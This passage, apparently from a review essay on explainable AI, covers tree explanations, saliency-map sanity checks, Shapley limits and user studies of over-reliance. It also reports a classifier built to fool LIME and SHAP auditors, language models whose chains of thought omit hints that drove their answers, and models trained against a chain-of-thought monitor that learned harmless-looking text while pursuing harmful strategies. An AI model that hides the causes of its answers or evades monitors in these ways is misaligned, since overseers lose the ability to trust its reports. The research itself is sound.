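The tree admits every patient with low oxygen. A patient who also has a fever follows the path "fever, low oxygen, admit", which reads as if she was admitted because of both conditions, but the abductive explanation is "low oxygen" alone. A program can find this explanation by dropping each condition in turn and checking whether any "send home" answer becomes reachable. Only dropping low oxygen makes one reachable, so the program keeps that condition and discards the fever.

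Moving the oxygen question to the top would fix the explanation for this patient but not for every patient. A patient with normal oxygen, a fever and no confusion would then go home by a path that includes the fever, although the tree sends home anyone with normal oxygen and no confusion. Every tree that makes the same decisions has this problem for some patients. The same happens in rule lists. Rudin's list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, but a trace of that prediction also includes the earlier checks on age and sex.

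Izza and colleagues proved that a path can be longer than the abductive explanation by any amount. They also tested trees from well-known learning programs on public data sets, and most had paths with unnecessary conditions. An algorithm can quickly remove these conditions from a single tree.

The path is still a faithful record of steps, since the program did check for fever. But the result distinguishes those steps from the facts the answer depended on, and a patient who wants to dispute a decision usually needs the facts. There can also be more than one abductive explanation. For a patient with a fever, low oxygen and confusion, "low oxygen" is one and "fever and confusion" is another, so someone still has to choose which to give.

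### Whether people learn from logic programs

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a test for machine learning. Its strongest form requires a program to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same examples alone. Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues applied this test in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), using inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns rules in formal logic from examples.

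One experiment compared how well people understood different logic programs. Programs were harder to understand when they were more complex or used symbols without meaningful names. A learning program that starts with "father" and "mother" may invent a symbol that covers both and call it "p1", leaving the reader to work out that it means "parent". This is a problem for learned rules in general, because a symbol helps readers only if they can name what it stands for.

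In another experiment, participants failed to learn a relation between objects from examples on their own, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition the computer had learned. This is direct evidence that people can learn something from a learned symbolic rule that they had failed to find for themselves.

Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021) that such rules can also do harm. Their participants learned to play simple two-person games, some with the help of a strategy that a computer had learned. The researchers proposed that an explanation helps only if the rule is not too complicated to learn and following it in one's head takes less effort than solving the problem without it. Explanations that met both conditions led to significantly better play than learning without an explanation, while those that did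 not led to significantly worse play.

The harmful explanations accurately stated a strategy in explicit logic, yet people would have done better without them. This is strong evidence against assuming that a symbolic explanation is good because it is exact. However, the experiments used small concepts and simple games, and they measured learning rather than whether a professional can catch a machine's mistake. They also compared symbolic explanations only with no explanation, so they can't show whether people would have learned more or less from an explanation of a neural network.

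### Inspection and repair

Defenders of the symbolic tradition can accept nearly all of this criticism and still reply that its systems can be inspected and repaired. Clancey could find the missing reasons and the hidden plan because he could read the rules. In a postscript to his critique, he credits the simple, uniform rules with letting the team build and test MYCIN quickly when little was known about expert systems. He adds that writing the medical knowledge explicitly allowed people to examine and improve it, and NEOMYCIN is an example. Rebuilding the digitalis program similarly led Swartout to think that the old version had misclassified thyroid function and advanced age as causes of sensitivity to the drug, when they mainly slow the drug's removal from the body.

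This is a good reply, within limits. The faults were in statements that people could point to, and they could change one statement without retraining the whole system. But the reply describes what a small group of researchers could do with a few hundred rules and access to the original authors. The French administrations can also read their code, but that hasn't enabled them to explain an allowance.

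A fair comparison would start with a task that a rule-based system and a neural network perform about equally well, such as calculating risk from hospital records. The rule base would have to be large, several years old and maintained by people who had not written it. The network would have the best available explanation methods. Researchers would plant the same faults in both systems, for instance by making asthma lower the predicted risk of death, and give separate teams the same amount of time to find and repair them. They would count the faults each team found, the new errors its repairs introduced and the hours it needed. Other teams would get only test results, to show whether the explanations helped.

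Parts of this comparison have been done. Specialists used TEIRESIAS to correct MYCIN's rules, and Anthropic had teams search a language model for a planted fault, but neither exercise compared a rule-based system with a neural network. The comparison would also leave out the tasks on which neural networks have the largest advantage, such as recognising what is in a photograph, because no rule-based system performs them well enough to be included.

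## Whether explanations of neural networks are accurate

Anyone repairing a neural network in such a comparison would need accurate explanations of what it computed. Nobody can check their accuracy by reading the network's arithmetic, so researchers have devised indirect tests.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. A saliency map that highlights a giraffe's neck is plausible, because people would look at the neck too, but it is unfaithful if the network was responding to the trees. People can't judge faithfulness by inspecting the map, because they would have to know already how the network worked, and then they would not need an explanation.

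Testing whether explanations help users also does not show whether they are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing the answers.

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers test for consequences a faithful explanation should have. One common test removes the parts an explanation marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. Another keeps only those parts and measures how much of the score remains.

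These tests can disagree. Suppose a network gives a photograph 0.9 for "giraffe" if it detects a long neck or a patched coat, and adds 0.1 if there are trees as well. In a photograph with all three, removing the neck does not change the score, because the coat is enough, while removing the trees lowers it by 0.1. The removal test therefore favours an explanation that names the trees. The other test favours the neck, because the neck alone scores 0.9 and the trees alone score 0. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that, because of such reversals, the choice of measure partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of explanation methods is also highly sensitive to what replaces a missing part.

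Jacovi and Goldberg expected critics to find counterexamples to every method, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They asked researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input, instead of declaring it faithful or not.

### Saliency maps of networks that know nothing

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on trained image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized one layer at a time, from the last to the first, until all the weights were random, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step.

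Simple saliency maps and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Integrated gradients adds up the effects of small changes on the way from a blank image to the photograph. Its outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network was randomized, but the distinction between pixels that counted for the label and pixels that counted against it disappeared almost at once.

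Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. An edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without a neural network, produced images very similar to some saliency maps. Those maps could look convincing simply because they traced the objects in the picture.

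In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of images may have caused the failures. A picture of a single digit contains nothing else to highlight, so the correct map for a trained network may resemble the map for a random one. They designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but both photographs for an untrained one.

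This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But someone with an ordinary photograph of one bird might still see the same map whether or not the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also did not repeat the test with shuffled labels. They accept the principle behind the checks but worry that the checks are too easy to pass to show which method is better.

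### Hiding a biased classifier from LIME and SHAP

Developers can also make explanations wrong on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that a program can easily tell the altered cases on which these two methods rely from real ones. They used this to disguise a biased classifier:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real case, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

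Here the biased classifier *f* decides by race alone, and the harmless classifier ψ decides by a made-up feature unrelated to race. A random forest trained on real and altered cases chooses which classifier to use. It sends real people's cases to *f* and most of the cases generated by LIME and SHAP to ψ.

The researchers tried this on COMPAS records for 6,172 defendants, crime data from 1,994 US communities, and data on 1,000 German loan applicants. For the loans, the biased classifier used gender, and the harmless one used loan payments as a share of income. The table shows how often the disguise kept race or gender from ranking first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the version designed to fool SHAP matched the biased classifier's decisions on real cases.

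| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions unchanged (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version designed to fool LIME left every real decision unchanged. For one defendant, the disguise changed LIME's weight for race from −0.42 to 0 and its weight for the made-up feature from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool, and when the harmless classifier used two made-up features, the disguise worked for only 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities.

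The experiment shows that a regulator can't rely on LIME and SHAP to audit a company with a reason to cheat. It doesn't show that they give inaccurate explanations of models that weren't designed to deceive. The kind of statistical audit that Norvig proposed would have exposed the classifier, because its decisions about real defendants still depended largely or entirely on race.

Researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a safeguard into its definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and the model's training must have prepared it for such changes. An explanation that relies on photographs with grey patches would not meet this definition if the network had never trained on such images.

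### What Shapley values cannot tell a user

Shapley values can also mislead people about a model that wasn't designed to deceive. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that increasing a feature with a negative Shapley value does not necessarily lower the model's score, although people may naturally assume it does.

Attribution methods give each feature a share of the model's score. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the shares must add up to the difference between the model's score for the case and its average score on a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image. Second, if the model is a sum of separate formulas, one for each feature, a feature's share must depend only on its own formula. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

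The theorem also requires a baseline that includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Finally, the model must come from a family flexible enough to fit the behaviour in question near the case and straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose that a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases, and has only the shares to go by. For any rule she might use,

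success rate on rising models ≤ 1 − success rate on falling models

where each rate is for the model on which her rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 on both sides, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Two models with a single input *x* show why:

*A*(*x*) = 0.8*x*² − *x*

*B*(*x*) = −0.2*x*

Let the baseline be *x* = 0 and the user's case *x* = 1. Both models give 0 at the baseline and −0.2 for the case. Since the shares must add up to the difference, *x* gets a share of −0.2 in both. If *x* rises to 1.1, *B*'s output falls to −0.22, as the user would expect, but *A*'s rises to about −0.13. The share correctly describes the overall change between 0 and 1, but she can't use it to predict what happens just beyond 1.

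The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might explain networks trained on real data more accurately. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would raise the network's score, and whether the feature mattered much. They found the true answers by changing one feature at a time and recording the score. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. However, the image tests covered single pixels, whereas LIME's users normally see results for patches of pixels.

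*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness in a test of 116 features from a sparse autoencoder. SHAP's estimates of how much a feature mattered correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with the effect of changing it, but not significantly with the direction of the effect.

To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply querying it many times. They estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of cases where a score depends on ten pixels of a watermark, without false alarms, provided the score can't change too abruptly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple models with correlated features, and proposes assigning shares to groups of features to avoid this limit.

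### Hints that language models leave out

Language models explain their answers in words, so researchers can also test an explanation by giving the model a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether the explanation mentions that reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that first appeared in July 2025, reviews the results of such tests. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option on the next question, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

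In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the prompt and examined cases in which the model switched to that answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans reported rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length. Such training therefore seems to make models acknowledge hints more often, but the rate depends heavily on the test. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) found that models systematically underreported hints in more than 9,000 test cases.

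In one example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out a calculation containing the value 0.8, which led to 4. An attribution graph of the network's internal computation showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would produce 4.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Every step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must include all the important causes of the answer, and the reasoning must be sound. For example, a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 has a long side of 13 and a perimeter of 30. If a model writes that the long side is 16 but then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter, it must have got the 13 in some way it did not write down. If it answers 32 because the prompt falsely stated that 5 + 12 + 13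 = 32, but does not mention the prompt, the text leaves out the real cause of the answer.

Some researchers think a language model's chain of thought can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, partly because a network can follow several routes to an answer at once, whereas a text presents one step after another. To find the square root of 144, a model may use the memorized fact that 12 × 12 = 144 and also calculate the root. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought, it can still answer 12. Much of the evidence for this account comes from small models, so the account may not apply in the same way to larger ones.

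Many researchers still assume that a model's chain of thought reflects its computation. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought based a method or safety argument on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate. Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, but they want developers to verify a chain of thought by other means before presenting it as an explanation.

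### Leaving out a cause or giving a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be accurate about everything it includes. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose chains of thought failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases where it had changed the answer. Then they replaced these chains of thought with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the text had contributed to those answers.

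Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that the models were summarising rather than hiding the cause. But this measure can be high even when a model rarely mentions the hint. If a model mentions it in one attempt out of ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, yet a user who reads a single answer would see no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. When the hint was in the prompt's formatting or metadata, the three small models rarely mentioned it, however many times they answered.

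Their best evidence comes from separating the effect of the hint from the effect of the text:

effect of the text = *P*(hinted answer | question, text written with the hint) − *P*(hinted answer | question, original text)

Neither prompt in this formula contains the hint, so any difference comes from the chain of thought. With the professor's hint, all three small models showed a difference, even though their chains of thought did not mention the professor. This counts against the view that a chain of thought is only an explanation made up after the decision. However, the reader still sees arguments for an answer without learning that a hint shaped them.

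For monitoring, an omission can be as serious as a false statement, because the missing cause may be the one a monitor needs to find. Training can make this problem worse. In an experiment cited by Barez and colleagues, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended partly on a monitor's verdict on their chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while carrying out harmful strategies.

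### Invented stories and true reasons

Hinton predicted that people who demanded reasons from neural networks would get made-up stories. The trigonometry answer and the model's account of adding 36 and 59 are clear examples. But Hinton thought this would happen because no short list of reasons could be true, and the hint tests do not fit that explanation. "The prompt gave C as the answer" is short, easy to understand and often the main reason for the model's choice. Since the model failed to give this explanation, the results also support the demand for better methods.

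They also support Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards, especially when a company has something to hide. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. Some researchers considered attention patterns in language models readable by design, until later work cast doubt on whether those patterns were faithful to the model's computation. A three-line rule list avoids this problem because the rules are the whole computation.

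In explainable AI, the findings support using LIME or a saliency map to form a hypothesis about a model and then testing it on the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already test their explanations by changing a network's internal activity, but an explanation may be incomplete even if one such change has the predicted effect.

### Tests with a known answer

Many of these disputes persist because nobody knows what the network did. Yona and Greenfeld avoided this problem by designing the task, and Slack and colleagues avoided it by building the classifier. Zaman and Srivastava have also published a benchmark for comparing measures of faithfulness. They acknowledge that a chain of thought might shorten the model's real reasoning or describe only one of several routes to the answer, and that researchers could tell which only in controlled settings where they know the routes the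 model used.

A convincing test would use many networks with known mechanisms, including some that rely on several causes at once and some whose builders had tried to disguise how they work. People who did not know the mechanisms would apply each explanation method. Others would then check the results against the known mechanisms, recording how often each method found the true causes, how often it named false ones, and whether it got the direction of each effect right. The methods would also have to predict what happens when researchers intervene in large models trained in the ordinary way, because a method might work only on networks built for the test.

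If a method did well at both stages, its users would have good reason to trust it on similar models and tasks. Hinton's case against requiring explanations would be much stronger if every method failed even when a short, true explanation was available. None of the studies described here includes both stages, and most of their known answers come from small networks or deliberately simple tasks.

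## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. The explainable AI movement promised that explanations would help users understand a system and trust it only as far as it is reliable. Researchers have to study users to find out whether explanations do this, and few did so in the movement's early years.

### Explanations built for their builders

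A book by Alan Cooper blames bad software on programmers who design it for themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, thought AI researchers were making the same mistake with explanations. To check, they examined a reading list that researchers in the field compiled for a 2017 workshop. They judged 17 of the papers to be about explainable AI, and only one of these based its method on research into how people explain things. Of the 14 that had something to evaluate, 4 used data from human behaviour to evaluate it. The sample was small, and they offered it only as an illustration. They also praised LIME's designers, who cited no research on how people explain things but ran several experiments with people.

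In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, although they often leave the alternative unsaid. For example, saying that Mr Jones opened a window because he was hot doesn't explain why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, or why Ms Smith, who sat closer to the window, didn't open it. People also expect one or two causes chosen from the many that contributed, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. They treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the speaker takes into account what the listener already knows.

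Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies small animals in photographs. Part of its knowledge looks like this:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |

When a user asks why a photograph shows a spider and not a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user doubts the count, it highlights the legs in the picture. A rule trace might instead list all five features, including that the animal has no stinger, which is also true of beetles.

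A list of feature weights has a similar fault. Suppose that SHAP gives the legs a share of +0.30 in the score for "spider" and −0.25 in the score for "beetle", while the missing stinger gets +0.10 in both. A user who sees only the shares for "spider" will think the missing stinger is a reason to choose "spider" over "beetle". Subtracting the "beetle" shares from the "spider" shares leaves 0.55 for the legs and 0 for the stinger, so of these two features, only the legs favor "spider" over "beetle". The calculation is easy, but it requires knowing which alternative the user has in mind.

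MYCIN met part of Miller's standard in the 1970s because doctors could ask follow-up questions and find out why it had ruled out an organism. LIME selects a few causes, but it chooses them by the size of their weights rather than by what the user needs to know.

Miller's findings concern everyday explanations between people. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg report that people disproportionately favour simple explanations over more probable ones, and do not judge an explanation mainly by how likely the cause is to be true. Designers who follow these preferences could therefore make explanations more convincing without helping anyone judge the system better.

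### Clancey and DARPA's psychologists

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), by the psychology team in DARPA's program, reviewed much of the same research. According to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, the team had four members, including Clancey, who had criticised MYCIN's unexplained rules four decades earlier.

About a quarter of the review's main text is a history of explanation in AI, including expert systems and tutoring programs such as Clancey's. Miller valued this older work too, mainly for what it could teach about design, but he wanted to build on newer theories because much of the social science on explanation came later.

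Mueller and colleagues also wanted researchers to report the participants, instructions and control groups in their experiments, as psychologists do, and to measure how well the person and the machine perform together. They pointed out that researchers often leave users to work out an explanation for themselves without acknowledging that this is part of the task.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

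A readable model is its own explanation, which might give it an advantage with users. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants in each group could read the formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw it as a black box. For ordinary apartments, all the versions gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

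In the first experiment, participants guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could read the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates on ordinary apartments, where the formula was more accurate than the people who adjusted its answers.

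The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Neither formula accounted for this unusual combination, so both added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could read the formula corrected the excessive price less than people who could not. For another apartment, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and a known sale price, people with any model did worse than people without one, and readable models led to larger errors than black boxes. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

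In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the readable formula disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that the details of the formula distracted people from the details of the apartment. That would also fit the first two experiments, in which the readable eight-feature formula did worst on several measures. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 1,000 people, who made more mistakes in working out a readable model's answer as the number of operations rose.

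The participants were laypeople using one kind of formula, and the evidence on mistakes comes from a few unusual apartments. The researchers chose those apartments by reading the formula and seeing how much it added for a bathroom. Caruana's doctors could find the asthma pattern in the same way. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against showing a model's workings to a busy user with a case to decide than against reading the model before anyone uses it.

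### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations make people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in those it reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. When the AI is so much better than people, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to accept the AI's answer more often.

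Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 42 of 50 reviews in each set and on 13 of 20 questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as words highlighted by LIME or a short argument written by a person. Workers judging reviews could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but copying the AI was not enough to earn it.

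On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement on this task or the other two.

In a task with two possible answers, the accuracy of a person with an AI is

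accuracy = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *R*

where *p* is how often the AI is right, *A* is how often the person accepts a right recommendation, and *R* is how often the person rejects a wrong one. Suppose that people without explanations accept 40 of the AI's 42 right answers and correct 4 of its 8 mistakes. With explanations, they accept 41 and correct 3. (These figures are invented.) Both groups get 44 of the 50 reviews right, but the second misses more of the AI's mistakes. This is roughly what happened with the beer reviews and the law questions, where explaining the AI's answer helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong.

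Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept advice they should have rejected, and under-reliance when they reject advice they should have accepted. In a hospital, an explanation that increased over-reliance could be dangerous even if it left overall accuracy unchanged, because missing a cancer may do far more harm than ordering an unnecessary test.

The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. An explanation may help most when its reader already knows enough to see that it is bad. The students who spotted the snow behind the wolves had some of this knowledge because they had taken a machine learning course.

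Users' opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. However, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

### More than a hundred experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

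*g* = (average with AI − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. They suggested that researchers might give less attention to explanations and more to how people and machines divide the work.

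Vaccaro and colleagues also found that how well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one study they cite, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

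The analysis is strong evidence against assuming that explanations improve decisions in general. It is weaker evidence that no explanation can help, because in an average over many tasks and methods, harm to novices could cancel out a benefit to specialists. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

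### Explanations from generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and by late October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). But this time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002).

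This is the most favourable large-scale result for explanations so far, but persuasion could produce it. Suppose that people alone are right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and people accept its advice at random. If they accept it half the time, they will be right 70% of the time. If a fluent explanation persuades them to accept it 90% of the time, they will be right 78% of the time without getting any better at recognising mistakes. They would still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues link explanations only to gains over people alone, but they link dividing the work between person and machine to better results on both comparisons.

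A chatbot's explanation may help users more than highlighted words do, because it can set out an argument or a calculation that they can check, while highlighted words mostly show where to look. Such an argument could help even if it did not describe how the model reached its answer.

The data are not enough to decide between these readings. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without them. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

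### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of explainable AI can object that these experiments tested the wrong explanations, but this is only partly convincing. LIME's highlights don't offer the contrasts or the conversation that Miller recommends, and some participants in Bansal and colleagues' pilot study were confused when the highlights didn't seem to match the AI's behaviour. However, neither explanations written by a person nor highlights for both possible answers raised accuracy significantly.

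The tasks in these studies are more open to criticism. Hardly anyone needs an explanation to tell whether a beer review is positive, and an online worker who spends 17 seconds on one is in a very different position from a doctor responsible for a patient. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that laboratory tasks may not represent practical use. People also use explanations for purposes other than making a single decision, such as finding faults in a model before its release.

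Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, objected in 2023 to the usual measure of over-reliance. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on one type of case and knows the AI is right 90% of the time. If the user accepts the AI's advice and it turns out to be wrong, many studies would count this as over-reliance, although she made the best decision she could with what she knew. The objection applies to any study that counts agreement with wrong answers as a fault, but it does not affect Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations did not raise overall accuracy.

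### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller came to think that the program's recommendation was part of the problem. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposed that programs should help people test their own hypotheses. In this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, the program presents evidence for and against each option a person is considering, and doesn't have to recommend one. He still thinks recommendations are appropriate in some cases, such as when an organisation makes a large number of decisions.

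*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to photographs of skin cancer. The user considers a possible diagnosis, and the program shows which features of the image support it and which count against it. It uses a measure called the weight of evidence, which in its standard form is

weight = ln [ *P*(feature | diagnosis) / *P*(feature | other diagnoses) ]

If an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other spots, its weight in favour of melanoma is ln 3, or about 1.1. If an even colour appears in 20% of melanomas and 50% of other spots, its weight is about −0.9. (These percentages are invented.) MYCIN also weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, but it ranked the hypotheses itself.

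Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared this approach with giving recommendations and with giving only explanations. People who saw the evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups and relied less on the AI. They were also slightly more likely than the group with recommendations to under-rely on it. These results directly support the proposal, although the team includes its inventor. The small rise in under-reliance could become harmful where the AI is much better than its users, because withholding its answer would withhold the best information available. The approach also does not solve the problem of faithfulness, since a neural network may still decide whether a border counts as irregular.

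### Real and sham explanations

An experiment with skin specialists could show whether explanations improve judgement or only persuade. It would use several hundred photographs with known biopsy results and an AI about as accurate as the specialists. Chance would assign each specialist to one of these groups:

- no AI
- the AI's recommendation and confidence
- the same with an explanation that has passed tests of faithfulness
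- the same with a sham explanation, equally plausible but unrelated to the AI's reasons
- evidence for and against each diagnosis, without a recommendation

The sham explanation works like a placebo in a drug trial. If it helped people as much as the real explanation, the benefit would not come from the real explanation's content. Another group could receive a chatbot's written argument, to test the more hopeful interpretation of the results on generative AI.

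The experiment would need to include many more AI mistakes than earlier experiments did. Bansal and colleagues' participants saw eight in each set of reviews, whereas an AI that is right 85% of the time would make about 45 in 300 photographs. The researchers should not add extra mistakes, because that would make the AI less reliable, and the specialists would be right to trust it less. The researchers should also compare each decision with the best one possible from the information on the screen, which would answer Jessica's objection.

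If specialists given real explanations corrected more of the AI's mistakes than those given sham ones, and accepted its right answers as often, the explanations would have helped as the movement promised, for that profession and that method. If they only agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, the explanations would be persuading them without helping them judge its answers.

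## Who asks for explanations and who supplies them

Explanations that persuade people without improving their judgement can still be valuable to a company that wants customers or regulators to accept its system. It therefore matters whether explainable AI researchers work on a scientific problem of their own or mostly supply what people outside the field ask for. Researchers with their own problem should abandon a method once tests show that it fails, but those who supply a demand may keep producing such methods for as long as somebody wants them.

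### A sociology of the field

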